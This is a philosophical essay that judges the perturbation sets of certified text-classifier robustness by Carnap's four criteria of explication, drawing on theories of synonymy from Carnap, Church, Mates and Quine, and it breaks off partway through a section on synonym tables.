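# Carnap's criteria of adequacy applied to the perturbation sets of certified text robustness

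## What is a perturbation set, and what are Carnap's four criteria?

In certified text robustness, a field of machine learning, researchers try to prove that a program for classifying texts gives the same answer for a text and its rewordings, within stated limits. "Rewording that keeps the meaning" is too vague a concept for a proof, so they must replace it with an exact one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a leading member of the Vienna Circle, called replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that can serve the same purpose "explication", and he gave four criteria for judging such replacements.

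### Classifiers, perturbation sets and certificates

A text classifier is a function f that takes a text x and returns one label from a fixed list. For IMDB, a standard test collection of film reviews, the labels are "positive" and "negative". Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because proposed laws would require it to disclose that it is one. Users can ask this in a nearly endless number of ways, including "Are you a Robot?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?", and the classifier has to give all of them the same label.

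Ordinary classifiers often change their label when an attacker replaces words with similar ones. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a review containing the words "made one of the best films". A neural network labels the review positive, but labels it negative once an attacker replaces "made" with "delivered", "best" with "better" and "films" with "movies". On IMDB reviews, a normally trained model was only 8% accurate when an attacker could choose the substitutions.

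Ruling out such failures takes a decision about which rewordings count. The outcome of that decision is the perturbation set S(x): the set of altered texts over which the classifier has to keep the answer it gives for x. In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) it appears as a function that takes a string and returns a finite set of strings, all of which ought to receive the same classification. A certificate is then a proof that

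f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

Some methods give a slightly weaker guarantee, with a stated probability of error. According to Casadio and colleagues, a probabilistic verifier typically has a 0.01% chance of wrongly reporting a result as established.

The condition requires the classifier's label to stay constant across S(x), but it doesn't require that label to be correct. A classifier that answers "positive" to every text satisfies it for any x and any S(x). *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds correctness by requiring f(x′) = f(x) = y, where y is the right label. Certified accuracy, the usual measure for reporting results, also includes correctness, since it is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate.

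The commonest perturbation set allows word substitutions. For each position i in the text, someone fixes a list T(i) of permitted words, which includes the word already there. The set contains every text that takes one word from each list:

S(x) = {(x₁′, …, x_L′) : x_i′ is in T(i) for every i from 1 to L},

where L is the number of words. Take the sentence "The film was surprisingly good". Let "film" have the substitutes "movie" and "picture"; let "surprisingly" have "unexpectedly" and "strangely"; let "good" have "decent", "fine" and "great"; and leave "The" and "was" as they are. Counting the original words, there are three choices at one position, three at another and four at the last, so S(x) has 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 members, one of which is the sentence itself. "The movie was unexpectedly good" is in the set. So is "The picture was strangely decent", a cooler verdict on the film. "I did not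 expect the film to be this good" is outside it, since no series of one-for-one swaps leads there.

*CluCERT* (2025) instead limits the number of changes, so a certificate covers texts that differ from the original in at most d words. A limit of one change would cut the 36 texts from the lists above to 8, and a limit of two would leave 24. Casadio and colleagues work with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a sentence, made so that similar texts tend to lie close together. The verifier tries to prove that the network assigns the same class to every point in a region of the embedding space. S(x) then consists of the texts whose embeddings fall inside the region. Such a region holds infinitely many points, and usually only a tiny fraction of them correspond to any sentence.

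### Why testing cannot replace the proof

When the set has only 36 texts, one can prove that the classifier is robust on it by running the classifier on every text and checking that all 36 labels agree. This becomes impractical for larger sets, and sets grow quickly because their size is the product of the lengths of the lists. A text of ten words with eight substitutes each has nine choices at every position, which makes 9¹⁰ texts, or about 3.5 billion. Jia and colleagues, who allow at most eight substitutes per word, calculate that an IMDB review has a median of 10³¹ permitted versions, and that one review has 10²⁷¹. A computer that classified a billion texts a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ years for the median review, more than 20,000 times the age of the universe.

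Testing a random sample reveals little about a set of that size. If one version in a million changes the label, 10³¹ versions include 10²⁵ failures, yet a random sample of a thousand has a 99.9% chance of containing none of them. These rare failures still matter because an attacker does not sample at random. Adding reworded copies of each review to the training data has a similar limitation, since the copies cover only a tiny fraction of the possible versions. Jia and colleagues found that this raised accuracy under attack on IMDB from 8% to 35%, so the classifier was still wrong on about two reviews in three.

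Researchers can also search deliberately for a version that changes the label. Finding one proves that the model is not robust for that text, but a failed search does not prove that it is robust, because the search may have missed such a version. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes inferring robustness from a failed attack as confusing a heuristic search with a "universal quantifier", a statement about all members of a set.

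Many proof methods calculate the worst case over a larger set that contains everything S(x) can produce. A proof for the larger set also covers S(x), but a failure leaves the question open because the bad case may lie outside S(x). Verification can therefore end with a proof, a counterexample or no result. The scoring described in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, distinguishes these outcomes. In that contest, whose benchmarks include one for text classification, a program earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, earns none for an undecided case and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

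A certificate applies only to the exact set it was proved for, as a rule change in the contest illustrates. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated region of inputs, to allow for rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changed the problem, because one program could prove the property for the stated region while another found a violation just beyond its edge, and in principle the judges could have had to call both correct. Since 2026 the organisers have checked the inputs of counterexamples against the original region with no tolerance. Likewise, a certificate for "The film was surprisingly good" covers 36 texts and gives no assurance about any other text, however close in wording. The program that computes f is a further concern, because *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verification methods that are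 sound in theory are in general not sound for a network as deployed. For the question of meaning, this matters less than the choice of set, since even a flawless proof over a badly chosen set would be about the wrong texts.

The condition f(x′) = f(x) has the same form whether x′ ranges over the 36 texts, the 8, or a set that includes "bad" among the substitutes for "good", so the mathematics doesn't determine which set to use. How useful a certificate is to someone worried about rewording depends on how well S(x) represents the rewordings they have in mind.

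### Explication and its two steps

Carnap presented the method of explication in chapter 1 of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Explication replaces a concept that is "more or less inexact" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*) with an exact one. Carnap called the original concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum.

Explication has two steps, and the first is to clarify the explicandum. The explicandum has no exact definition yet, or it would not need explication, but examples and informal remarks can show which use of a word is meant. Someone explicating "salt" can say that they mean the stuff in the kitchen, not the wide class of compounds that chemists call salts. Someone explicating "true" can say that they mean the word as witnesses and scientists apply it to statements, not as in "a true friend". Carnap considered a term's meaning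 clear enough for practical purposes when a listener can correctly predict how the speaker will apply it in most simple, ordinary cases. He complained that philosophers often skip this step and immediately start answering questions such as "What is causality?" or "What is justice?"

The second step is to specify the explicatum by giving explicit rules for its use, ideally a definition. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, points out that this step must use the vocabulary of the theory to which the explicatum will belong, which the first step does not yet use. For kitchen salt, the explicatum is sodium chloride (NaCl), and chemical vocabulary first appears at this step.

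Carnap held that it makes sense to ask whether an explication is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another, but not whether it is right or wrong, because its starting point is inexact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, adds that, as a consequence, one concept can have several explicata for different purposes, and an explicatum can later become the starting point of a further explication.

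### The four criteria

Carnap's first criterion is similarity. The explicatum must be usable "in most cases in which the explicandum has so far been used", but "considerable differences are permitted". In his temperature example, a person enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside, and finds it warmer the second time, although the thermometer shows no change. People conclude that they were mistaken about the room and keep the concept of temperature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a more recent example, the definition of "planet" that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2006. The definition requires that a body orbit the Sun, have enough mass to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Eight of the nine bodies that people had called planets kept the name, and Pluto lost it.

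The second criterion, exactness, requires stating the rules for using the explicatum "in an exact form", so as to give the concept a place in "a well-connected system of scientific concepts". Brun argues that this does not require formal logic, though many readers have thought it does, and cites the explication of "fish", which uses only the ordinary technical terms of zoology.

The third criterion is fruitfulness. A fruitful concept is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements", by which Carnap meant empirical laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one. An exact concept is not necessarily fruitful. Carnap recalled that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, hoped to find laws connecting it with other quantities, found none, and dropped the concept. The concept of temperature survived because it occurs in many laws.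 However, Carnap did not explain how to count general statements, and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, any such statement has endless trivial variations. A long list of results is therefore weak evidence of fruitfulness if they are all versions of the same result.

Carnap ranked simplicity last, requiring the explicatum to be "as simple as the more important requirements (1), (2), and (3) permit". He measured simplicity first by the form of the definition and then by the form of the laws in which the concept appears. In practice, it decides between candidates that are otherwise about equally good. Scientists keep many complicated concepts because they are useful, so simplicity does not justify a definition that serves its purpose badly.

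All four criteria are matters of degree. On Brun's reading of Carnap, an explicatum is adequate when it meets them to a sufficient degree, and how much is sufficient depends on the concept's role in the theory. The first three can also conflict. Carnap didn't say how to weigh them against each other, and his remarks on their importance are not all consistent. In 1963 he called greater precision the "only essential requirement" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but his most detailed example from 1950 depends on fruitfulness.

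### Fish and Piscis

That example is the word "fish". According to Carnap, its everyday meaning before modern zoology was roughly an animal that lives in water, so people who called whales fish were using the word correctly. Zoologists replaced this concept, which Carnap calls Fish, with a narrower one he named Piscis, which covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. The two concepts do not coincide even approximately. Whales and seals, for example, are Fish but not Piscis.

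Carnap argued that when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they changed a rule of language rather than correcting an error of fact, although factual discoveries gave them the motive. The change was conventional in that they could instead have defined a concept, Piscis*, that kept whales and seals and so stayed much closer to ordinary speech. Carnap thought Piscis* could be just as exact as Piscis, the concept they chose, although "lives in water" leaves frogs and otters undecided until someone adds a rule for them. The zoologists' reason for choosing Piscis was factual. Animals that merely live in water share few other properties, while those that are also cold-blooded, have a backbone and breathe through gills share many, so a zoologist can say far more that holds of every Piscis than of every Fish. Carnap thought the zoologists were right to give up some similarity to ordinary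 usage for this fruitfulness.

Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that a philosopher who proceeds this way does not solve the original problem but only manages "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that a more precise language can expose the confusion behind them. His reply is stronger for some concepts than for others. Zoologists lost nothing they needed when they moved whales out of the class of fish, because they could still say whatever they liked about whales under another name. But a person who asks a chatbot in an unforeseen wording whether it is human still wants the answer, however a definition classifies that wording. Departing from the ordinary concept here loses something that the ability to make more general statements does not automatically make up for, and this loss should be counted under the similarity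 criterion.

In Carnap's terms, the explicandum is rewording that preserves meaning, and the proposed explicatum is membership in S(x). The formula for S(x) is the kind of explicit rule that his second step requires. It defines the simplest kind of concept in Carnap's classification, one that sorts cases into those that belong and those that do not. "The picture was strangely decent" is either in the set or out of it, although a reader might say that it keeps most but not all of the original's meaning. Of the four criteria for judging the explicatum, similarity concerns whether the 36 texts are the ones a competent reader would accept, and exactness concerns whether the definition settles every case. Fruitfulness depends on what general statements, such as a certificate, one can establish with the set, and simplicity depends on how complicated the definition is. All of this presupposes Carnap's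 first step, which is to say what "the same meaning" was supposed to cover.

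## Which concept of "same meaning" is the set supposed to replace?

De Benedetto (2023) explains that Carnap's first step is to give some cases where the concept applies, some where it does not, and a description or partial rules of use. Working through such cases can reveal that one word stands for two concepts. Carnap found this with "probability", which sometimes means how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis and sometimes how often something happens in the long run. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, recounts that scholars had been criticising one another's definitions of probability, while Carnap asked what each of them was trying to define.

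"The same meaning" is a loose phrase, and most certification papers skip Carnap's first step, which is to clarify the informal concept before replacing it. Casadio and colleagues report that most work in their field assumes a program can generate rewordings that are guaranteed to keep the original meaning. They warn that a sentence's meaning can be subjective and depend on context. When they had two people check a sample of rewordings, they asked separately whether the meaning was the same and whether the label was still correct.

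### Four candidates

Two texts have the same truth conditions if they are true in the same possible circumstances. For questions, the counterpart is that the same facts settle both. Two texts have the same content for a given reader if that reader takes them to convey the same thing, including hints and tone. They have the same intent if a writer could use either to accomplish the same thing. They have the same correct label if the same label on the classifier's list is right for both.

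The condition f(x′) = f(x) makes sense only if x′ has the same correct label as x, but two texts can share a label without one being a rewording of the other. "The film was surprisingly good" and "I have watched this western eleven times" are both positive, for example. If S(x) contained every text with the same correct label as x, a certificate for one correctly classified positive review would prove that the classifier recognises all positive reviews. People build the classifier because they have no rule for telling which texts are positive, so nobody can write down such a set in advance.

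How much of a text's meaning must be preserved to keep its label depends on which labels are used. One of the datasets that Casadio and colleagues use contains medical and non-medical queries. Experts had graded the medical ones by risk, and the team merged the grades into a single class. When they asked Vicuna, a language model, to reword a question about headaches after eating too little, it added low blood sugar as the cause. The result is still a medical query, so the merged label still applies, but the team notes that such invented details would do more damage if the risk grades were in use. They also cite work by Jia and colleagues on entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing "good" with "best" can change the right answer in that task, though it would not change the label of most film reviews.

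Two texts with the same truth conditions can also need different labels. An insult and a neutral word may apply to exactly the same people, but a classifier for toxic comments has to tell them apart. Researchers have verified networks for this task too.

### One word of negation

One of the rules Casadio and colleagues use to alter texts negates a verb. It turns "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" into "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" The same fact settles both questions. Someone who sends either one wants to know whether they are talking to a machine, and a classifier that looks for such questions should give both the same label. But the clauses "you are a chatbot" and "you are not a chatbot" cannot both be true, so anyone who compares the clauses will say that the rule has reversed the meaning.

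A reader may still notice a difference, since the negated version suggests that the writer hopes to have reached a human. The difference also matters when the chatbot replies. If it answered only "That's correct", it would be admitting to being a machine if asked the original question, but denying it if asked the negated one. The two texts are therefore interchangeable for the classifier that sorts incoming questions, but not for the whole system.

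Adding a negation has different effects in other tasks. In the medical data it would turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee", and Casadio and colleagues excluded negation there because it makes the label ambiguous. In film reviews it usually reverses the label, as when "the movie was good" becomes "the movie was not good". If the aim is to keep the label, a blanket rule allowing or banning negation would therefore be wrong for at least one of these tasks.

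The opposite mismatch occurs too. One question in the chatbot data is whether, supposing computers can feel emotions, that would "make you a computer or an actual human". The rewording has "make it a machine or a person" instead. Both annotators rated the two questions as close in meaning but judged that the label had changed. Replacing "you" with "it" turned a question about the chatbot into a question about computers in general.

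A rewording can also lose the user's intent while keeping similar words. A user of a medical forum asked "Where did my period go??", and one of Vicuna's rewordings was "I seem to have misplaced my period". The user meant that they had missed a period, but the rewording takes the phrase literally. A definition that compares words or literal truth conditions cannot exclude this rewording.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) concluded from examples like these, in *The King is Naked*, that robustness to word substitution, a notion adapted from work on images, covers too little of language. A model that is robust to word substitutions in "the movie was good" may classify "the film was nice" correctly and still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller". They proposed generating altered texts by linguistic rules and keeping only those that an ideal judge, which they call an oracle, would accept as belonging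 to the task. For film reviews, the oracle would accept any text that expresses a verdict on a film but reject a recipe.

Their definition requires that a model's average performance on the altered texts fall at most a small amount τ below its usual performance p:

average performance on altered texts ≥ p − τ.

Under this definition, "the movie was not good" is a legitimate alteration of "the movie was good", and the model passes by changing its answer. It is reasonable to want this from a classifier, and *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of certification methods, reports the criticism behind it. But the oracle preserves relevance to the task. A certificate that requires f(x′) = f(x) needs a narrower concept, because it would count the correct change of answer as a failure.

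### Carnap's own definitions of sameness of meaning

Wagner (2012), in *Carnap's ideal of explication and naturalism*, lists synonymy, or sameness of meaning, among the concepts that Carnap explicated in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). Carnap's book gives a coarse definition and a finer one, both for constructed languages with explicit rules.

The coarse concept is logical equivalence, which Carnap called L-equivalence. A state-description describes one complete possible state of affairs by listing, for each of the language's simplest sentences, either that sentence or its negation. Two sentences are logically equivalent if they hold in the same state-descriptions. If a language's only simplest sentences are p and q, there are four state-descriptions. The sentence "p" holds in two of them, and "p, and either q or not q" holds in the same two, so they are equivalent.

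Logical equivalence is an exact version of sameness of truth conditions, and it admits strange rewordings. "The film was surprisingly good, and either it rained or it did not" is equivalent to "The film was surprisingly good". Adding more such empty clauses preserves the equivalence, so the set of equivalents is infinite. But if a formal language has separate simple predicates for "film" and "movie", some state-description will list a thing as a film and not as a movie, and the two words will not count as equivalent. The logician Alonzo Church noted in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief* (1954) that the definition therefore has to exclude contradictory state-descriptions. This requires first stipulating that films and movies are the same things, as Carnap did with what he called meaning postulates. The lists T(i) of permitted words play a comparable role in a perturbation set.

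Carnap's finer definition, intensional isomorphism, also requires the two sentences to have the same structure. In Church's simplified form, two sentences are isomorphic if one can be turned into the other through a series of steps, each of which renames variables, replaces a name with a logically equivalent name, or replaces a predicate with a logically equivalent predicate. This definition excludes empty clauses about the weather because they change the structure.

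The most common perturbation set works in nearly the same way. The formula for S(x) also keeps the structure fixed and replaces words one at a time from lists. If each list contained only logically equivalent words, every text in the set would be isomorphic to the original. The lists in the running example also contain words that are not equivalent. Even if we count "film", "movie" and "picture" as equivalent, and "surprisingly" and "unexpectedly" as well, "strangely" adds oddness, a film can be decent or fine without being good, and it can be good without being great. That leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 isomorphic texts out of 36, including the original. "I did not expect the film to be this good" has a different structure, so it is not isomorphic to the original whatever the lists contain.

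Church thought Carnap's definition needed two amendments. First, he required exchanged words to be synonymous, not just logically equivalent, because logically equivalent predicates can differ in meaning. His example used Fermat's Last Theorem, which was then unproved. For positive whole numbers n, let P mean that n is less than 3, and let Q mean that there are positive whole numbers x, y and z with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. If the theorem is true, P and Q are logically equivalent, but a person can believe that some number satisfies Q and not P without believing that some number satisfies P and not P. Second, Church allowed a single word to be exchanged for a synonymous phrase, so that "fortnight" may replace "period of fourteen days". He called the result synonymous isomorphism.

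Church's second amendment would admit rewordings that one-for-one substitution excludes. The drawback of his first is that the definition of synonymous sentences now presupposes a list of synonymous words. Church accepted this and said that the rules of a language would have to settle which words are synonymous. For English he had to settle it himself, and he decided more or less arbitrarily that "fortnight" means a period of fourteen days and not a period of two weeks, since dictionaries either left the point open or disagreed. The makers of a perturbation set must make the same kind of decision when they fill the lists T(i).

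### Mates's objection

In 1950 the philosopher Benson Mates raised an objection that, if sound, would leave no two different expressions with the same meaning. Applied to the running example, it compares two statements:

1. Nobody doubts that whoever believes that the film was good believes that the film was good.
2. Nobody doubts that whoever believes that the film was good believes that the movie was good.

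Statement 1 looks true, but statement 2 looks false, or at least could be false, because a philosopher wondering what makes two beliefs identical may well doubt it. The only difference is that "movie" has replaced one occurrence of "film" in statement 2. If synonyms can replace each other everywhere without turning a truth into a falsehood, "film" and "movie" are not synonyms. The same argument works for any other pair of supposed synonyms. Mates held that it applies as much to synonymy in general as to Carnap's isomorphism.

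Church replied that the philosopher's doubt is about words, namely whether everyone who satisfies the English phrase "believes that the film was good" also satisfies the phrase with "movie". He supported this with a translation argument using "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days", which have the same German translation because German has no single word for a fortnight. Translated into German, the report that Mates doubts one belief statement and not the other contradicts itself. "Film" and "movie" would work too, since German uses "Film" for both. Hilary Putnam, whom Carnap partly supported, took the objection more seriously and proposed modifying isomorphism in nearly the opposite direction to Church.

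Church's reply persuades only those who already grant that the German sentence keeps the whole meaning of the English ones. Those who side with Mates can say that the translation loses exactly the difference in dispute. *Carnap's Semantics in Retrospect* traces the problem to Carnap's 1947 book, which it says did not analyse its basic concepts far enough to treat belief sentences convincingly.

The dispute matters less for certificates than for the theory of meaning. Few film reviews depend on what one person doubts about another's beliefs, and a set can be useful without guaranteeing that its members are interchangeable in every sentence. But the objection identifies a kind of text in which word lists fail. In "The director insists on calling it a film, not a movie", replacing "film" with "movie" produces nonsense. The two words are about as close to synonymous as English words get, but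 the substitution fails because the sentence is partly about the words themselves.

### Quine's doubt and the test by speakers' responses

Willard Van Orman Quine's criticism was more basic, because he doubted that there was any clear concept of synonymy to explicate. Until someone defines synonymy, he wrote, there is "nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about" in declaring two expressions synonymous. If Quine is correct, Carnap's first step cannot succeed for "same meaning", and no perturbation set can be more or less similar to the explicandum.

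Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, answered with a procedure for finding out what a word means to a speaker. Two linguists study the German of a speaker called Karl and find out which things he calls "Pferd". One translates the word as "horse", and the other as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, both translations fit every real thing. On the view Carnap attributed to Quine, the choice between them is therefore a matter of convenience. Carnap replied that a linguist can describe a horse with one horn in the middle of its forehead, or show Karl a picture of one, and ask whether he would call it a "Pferd". Karl's answer is evidence for one translation and against the other. A word's intension for a speaker is the general condition that a thing, real or merely possible, must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Two expressions are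 synonymous for a speaker at a given time if they have the same intension for that speaker at that time.

By this procedure, several of the 36 texts differ in meaning. A linguist could describe a film that is competently made and pleasant enough but not memorable. A speaker who would call it "decent" but refuse to call it "good" does not treat the words as synonyms. A speaker might also call a film "strangely good" but not "surprisingly good" if some bizarre feature made it good and everyone had predicted that it would be. Even "film" and "movie" could differ in meaning for someone who calls a three-minute abstract work in a gallery a film but would never call it a movie. They might not differ for another speaker, so the perturbation set that fits one reader's usage may not fit another's.

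Carnap knew that speakers would not have an answer for every case. He distinguished a word's vagueness for things that exist from its vagueness for things that could exist. "Mensch", the German for "human being", is hardly vague for the animals now alive, but Karl has never had to decide whether it applies to a creature halfway between a man and a dog or a man and a hawk. Carnap concluded that Karl does not completely understand his own word. Most readers have likewise never had to decide whether "strangely decent" keeps the meaning of "surprisingly good". Carnap recorded this by stating two conditions for a word, one for cases the speaker accepts and one for cases the speaker rejects, with a zone of vagueness between them that S(x) lacks.

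Carnap also restricted intension to the part of meaning that is relevant to truth. He left out emphasis and emotional associations, although he granted that they may matter a great deal for a sentence's effect on a listener. The restriction is sensible for logic but awkward for film reviews, because a classifier of opinions has to register the part of meaning that Carnap set aside. For example, "film" and "flick" may apply to the same things for a speaker, but a review that calls its subject a flick may still sound more dismissive. Sameness of content for a reader therefore covers more of meaning than Carnap's synonymy does, though his method of asking speakers suits it. In a note he praised the philosopher Arne Naess for questionnaires that came closer to this wider concept. Naess showed people pairs of sentences in a context and asked whether both expressed the same assertion to them, and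 whether they could imagine circumstances in which they would accept one and reject the other.

Carnap extended the procedure to a robot that answers questions about whether a word applies. An investigator who has the robot's blueprint can use the laws of physics to calculate its response to any input, without questioning it. Carnap considered this more powerful than observing behaviour because it can give a general answer. Certification likewise calculates a network's responses from its structure. It shows what the classifier treats alike, which is not the same as what readers treat alike. The standard has to come from human speakers, because if S(x) were defined as the texts that the classifier treats like x, every classifier would be robust by definition.

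In reply to Quine, the procedure shows that claims about meaning can be wrong, since a prediction about Karl's answers can fail. A sceptic can respond that Karl's answers reflect his beliefs about the world as well as the meanings of his words, and that the linguist has to phrase the questions in words whose meaning is already settled. Carnap regarded such difficulties as the ordinary uncertainty of empirical research, which also affects the study of what words apply to. He also reports that Quine and Morton White expected any successful explication of concepts like sameness of meaning to be a matter of degree, and on this the sceptics may well be right. Casadio and colleagues in effect agreed when they had their annotators rate sameness of meaning on a scale from 1 to 4. If the explicandum has degrees, a set that only admits or excludes texts needs a cutoff, which the concept itself doesn't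 determine.

Carnap also replied to Quine that an exact concept does not need a clear forerunner in ordinary speech, because its usefulness in building further theory can justify it. This may be enough for the logician, but Strawson's objection raises the question of whether it is enough for someone who relies on a certificate.

### Does the set change the subject?

Strawson, who objected that explication changes the subject, also held that constructed languages depend on ordinary language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that this view presupposes a sharp boundary between the two. He argued that any boundary would be arbitrary, because the precision of scientific language grew gradually out of everyday speech. He also denied that present-day English has special authority, since people could have grown up with very different languages.

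His main defence, that precise language exposes confusion, works for problems that arise from confusion, but the worry about unforeseen wordings of the chatbot question is not such a problem. If a court had to decide whether a customer had asked the question, it would go by ordinary English, not by a company's lists of synonyms. Replacing "rewording that keeps the meaning" with S(x) does not solve that problem for any text outside S(x).

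The set can fail to match the ordinary concept in two ways. Under-inclusion leaves out texts that do mean the same, so users have no guarantee for those texts. Over-inclusion admits texts that do not mean the same, so the certificate can guarantee an error. If a set contains both "the movie was good" and "the movie was bad", a certificate for it proves that the classifier gives both the same label and is therefore wrong about one of them.

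An explication from computer science largely escapes the charge. As Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) discuss in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, Alan Turing replaced the idea of a procedure that a person can carry out by fixed rules with the exact idea of what a Turing machine can compute. Several other definitions, devised independently, turned out to pick out the same procedures, which is good evidence that the exact concept had not drifted from the original. Ladha and colleagues find no comparable agreement on "feasible" computation, which means different things in different branches of the field, so an exact definition tends to sharpen one use at the expense of others.

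Like "feasible", "same meaning" has independent definitions that do not converge. Logical equivalence admits infinitely many versions of the film review, isomorphism admits about six texts from the lists, and the lists yield 36. Speakers, if asked, would give differing answers. *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, by Dutilh Novaes and Reck, argues that Carnap's demands for similarity and fruitfulness are in tension in general. When independent definitions do not converge, there is no outside check on how much similarity someone has given up to get a proof.

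The charge of changing the subject applies when a certificate's makers say that the classifier is robust to rewording. It does not apply if they say only that the classifier gives these 36 texts the same label, because that claim is just about those texts.

### The set as a model of an attacker

A certification researcher can therefore decline to make the second claim and treat S(x) as a threat model, a statement of what an attacker may do to a text, rather than an explication of a concept. Similarly, a safe can be rated against certain tools without analyzing the concept of burglary. If an attacker can only replace words with others from fixed lists, the certificate shows that the attack will fail, whether or not "decent" means the same as "good".

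Some perturbation sets model how people mistype rather than which sentences share a meaning. Casadio and colleagues also alter single characters, producing "Are yovu a robot?" and "Are you a ronot?" One of their rules replaces a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, and they never alter the first or last letter of a word. "Ronot" is not a synonym of "robot", so the set should be tested by comparing it with real typing errors.

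For word substitution this reading is less convincing, because it does not explain why the label should stay the same. If an attacker may replace "good" with "bad", an accurate classifier ought to change its answer. The requirement f(x′) = f(x) is reasonable only when the attacker's changes do not alter the correct label, so the set still needs a condition on content. Attackers have their own reasons to meet that condition. Someone who rewords an advertisement to get it past a spam filter still needs the recipient to understand what is for sale. But a real attacker is not limited to the defender's lists and can use any wording that gets the message across, so the defender needs to know which wordings do that in order to model the attacker.

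La Malfa and Kwiatkowska make a related point in terms from computer security, where a "red team" attacks a system and a "blue team" defends it. They call their work a "purple-team" effort because they want attackers and defenders to measure success by the same standard, robustness to the linguistic phenomena that matter to people. The threat-model reading thus removes the need for an explication when a known mechanical process produces the changes. But when a person chooses the words to convey something to someone else, this reading replaces "same meaning" with "gets the same message across", which is no more exact.

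Researchers have applied Carnap's criteria to other concepts in computing. In *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) use similarity, exactness and fruitfulness to measure how well a piece of information explains something. They assert, without much argument, that explication and explainable information are similar enough for the criteria to apply to both. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) also treats the three criteria as things to measure. Chen, crediting earlier work by Wang, uses all four criteria to compare six definitions of intelligence, including scores on IQ tests and the ability to predict. No published work appears to apply the criteria to perturbation sets, and certification researchers do not generally present their sets as explications. Judging the sets by Carnap's criteria is therefore a reconstruction,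 and the verdicts rest on argument from his texts and from the certification experiments.

The reconstruction needs a single explicandum, and sameness of content for competent readers is the best of the four candidates. Truth conditions leave out tone, which can decide the label of a review. Intent often depends on circumstances that the text does not reveal. Sameness of label would count texts as rewordings of each other even if they had nothing else in common. Researchers can at least ask readers about content, as Carnap and Naess proposed, and the answers can count against a set. Every member must also have the same correct label, because otherwise a certificate could guarantee that the classifier mislabels one of them. By the standard of same content, the negated chatbot question is a doubtful rewording of the original. A company would still want its classifier to recognise both as ways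 of asking whether one is talking to a machine, but that is a different concept and would need its own set.

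## How exact are the definitions in use?

Carnap's criterion of exactness covers more than sharp boundaries. Brun finds five qualities in Carnap's use of "exact" and "precise". The rules for using the new concept must be explicit and in the vocabulary of the target theory. They must leave no ambiguity and produce no contradictions or paradoxes. They should settle as many cases as possible, so that the new concept is less vague than the old one. A concept can also be more exact by allowing finer distinctions, as a temperature in degrees does compared with "warm".

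Brun does not treat the five as equally important. There is no explication without explicit rules, and an ambiguous or contradictory explicatum is inadequate whatever its other merits. Vagueness is a matter of degree. Carnap wrote that the explicatum must be less vague than the explicandum, but Brun asks only that it not be more vague, because zoologists would have had good reason to prefer Piscis to Fish even if the two concepts had been equally vague. Brun treats finer distinctions as a merit that an explicatum can lack, and weighs them together with fruitfulness and simplicity.

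Carnap also wanted a defined concept to have a place in a system of concepts. He valued Gottlob Frege's definition of the number two because it used logical terms, although hardly anyone had found "two" vague. *Broadening Explication* (Österblom, 2025) lists explicitness, sharpness and connectedness as separate criteria in a modified version of Carnap's method.

In practice, a perturbation set is explicitly defined if two people with the same definition and the same data would compute the same S(x) for every text x.

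### Synonym tables

The formula that builds S(x) from lists of permitted words is explicit, so the exactness of the set depends on how someone fills the lists. Jia and colleagues start from an embedding of 50,000 words that other researchers had "counter-fitted", or adjusted so that words with opposite meanings lie far apart. For each word w they take the eight nearest words and drop any that lie beyond a fixed distance. The remaining words are the neighbours of w, written N(w). They then test each neighbour in its place in the text with a language model, a program that estimates how probable a sequence of words is. A neighbour becomes a permitted substitute only if

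log P(passage with the substitute) ≥ log P(original passage) − 5,

where the passage extends six words to either side. With natural logarithms, subtracting 5 corresponds to dividing by about 148. So "picture" may replace "film" if "The picture was surprisingly good" is at least 1/148 as probable as the original sentence.

The rule is applied entirely by computation, and it even covers words missing from the embedding, which get no substitutes. A classifier could exploit this by basing its answers on these fixed words. To prevent this, the team deletes them from the film reviews before classification.

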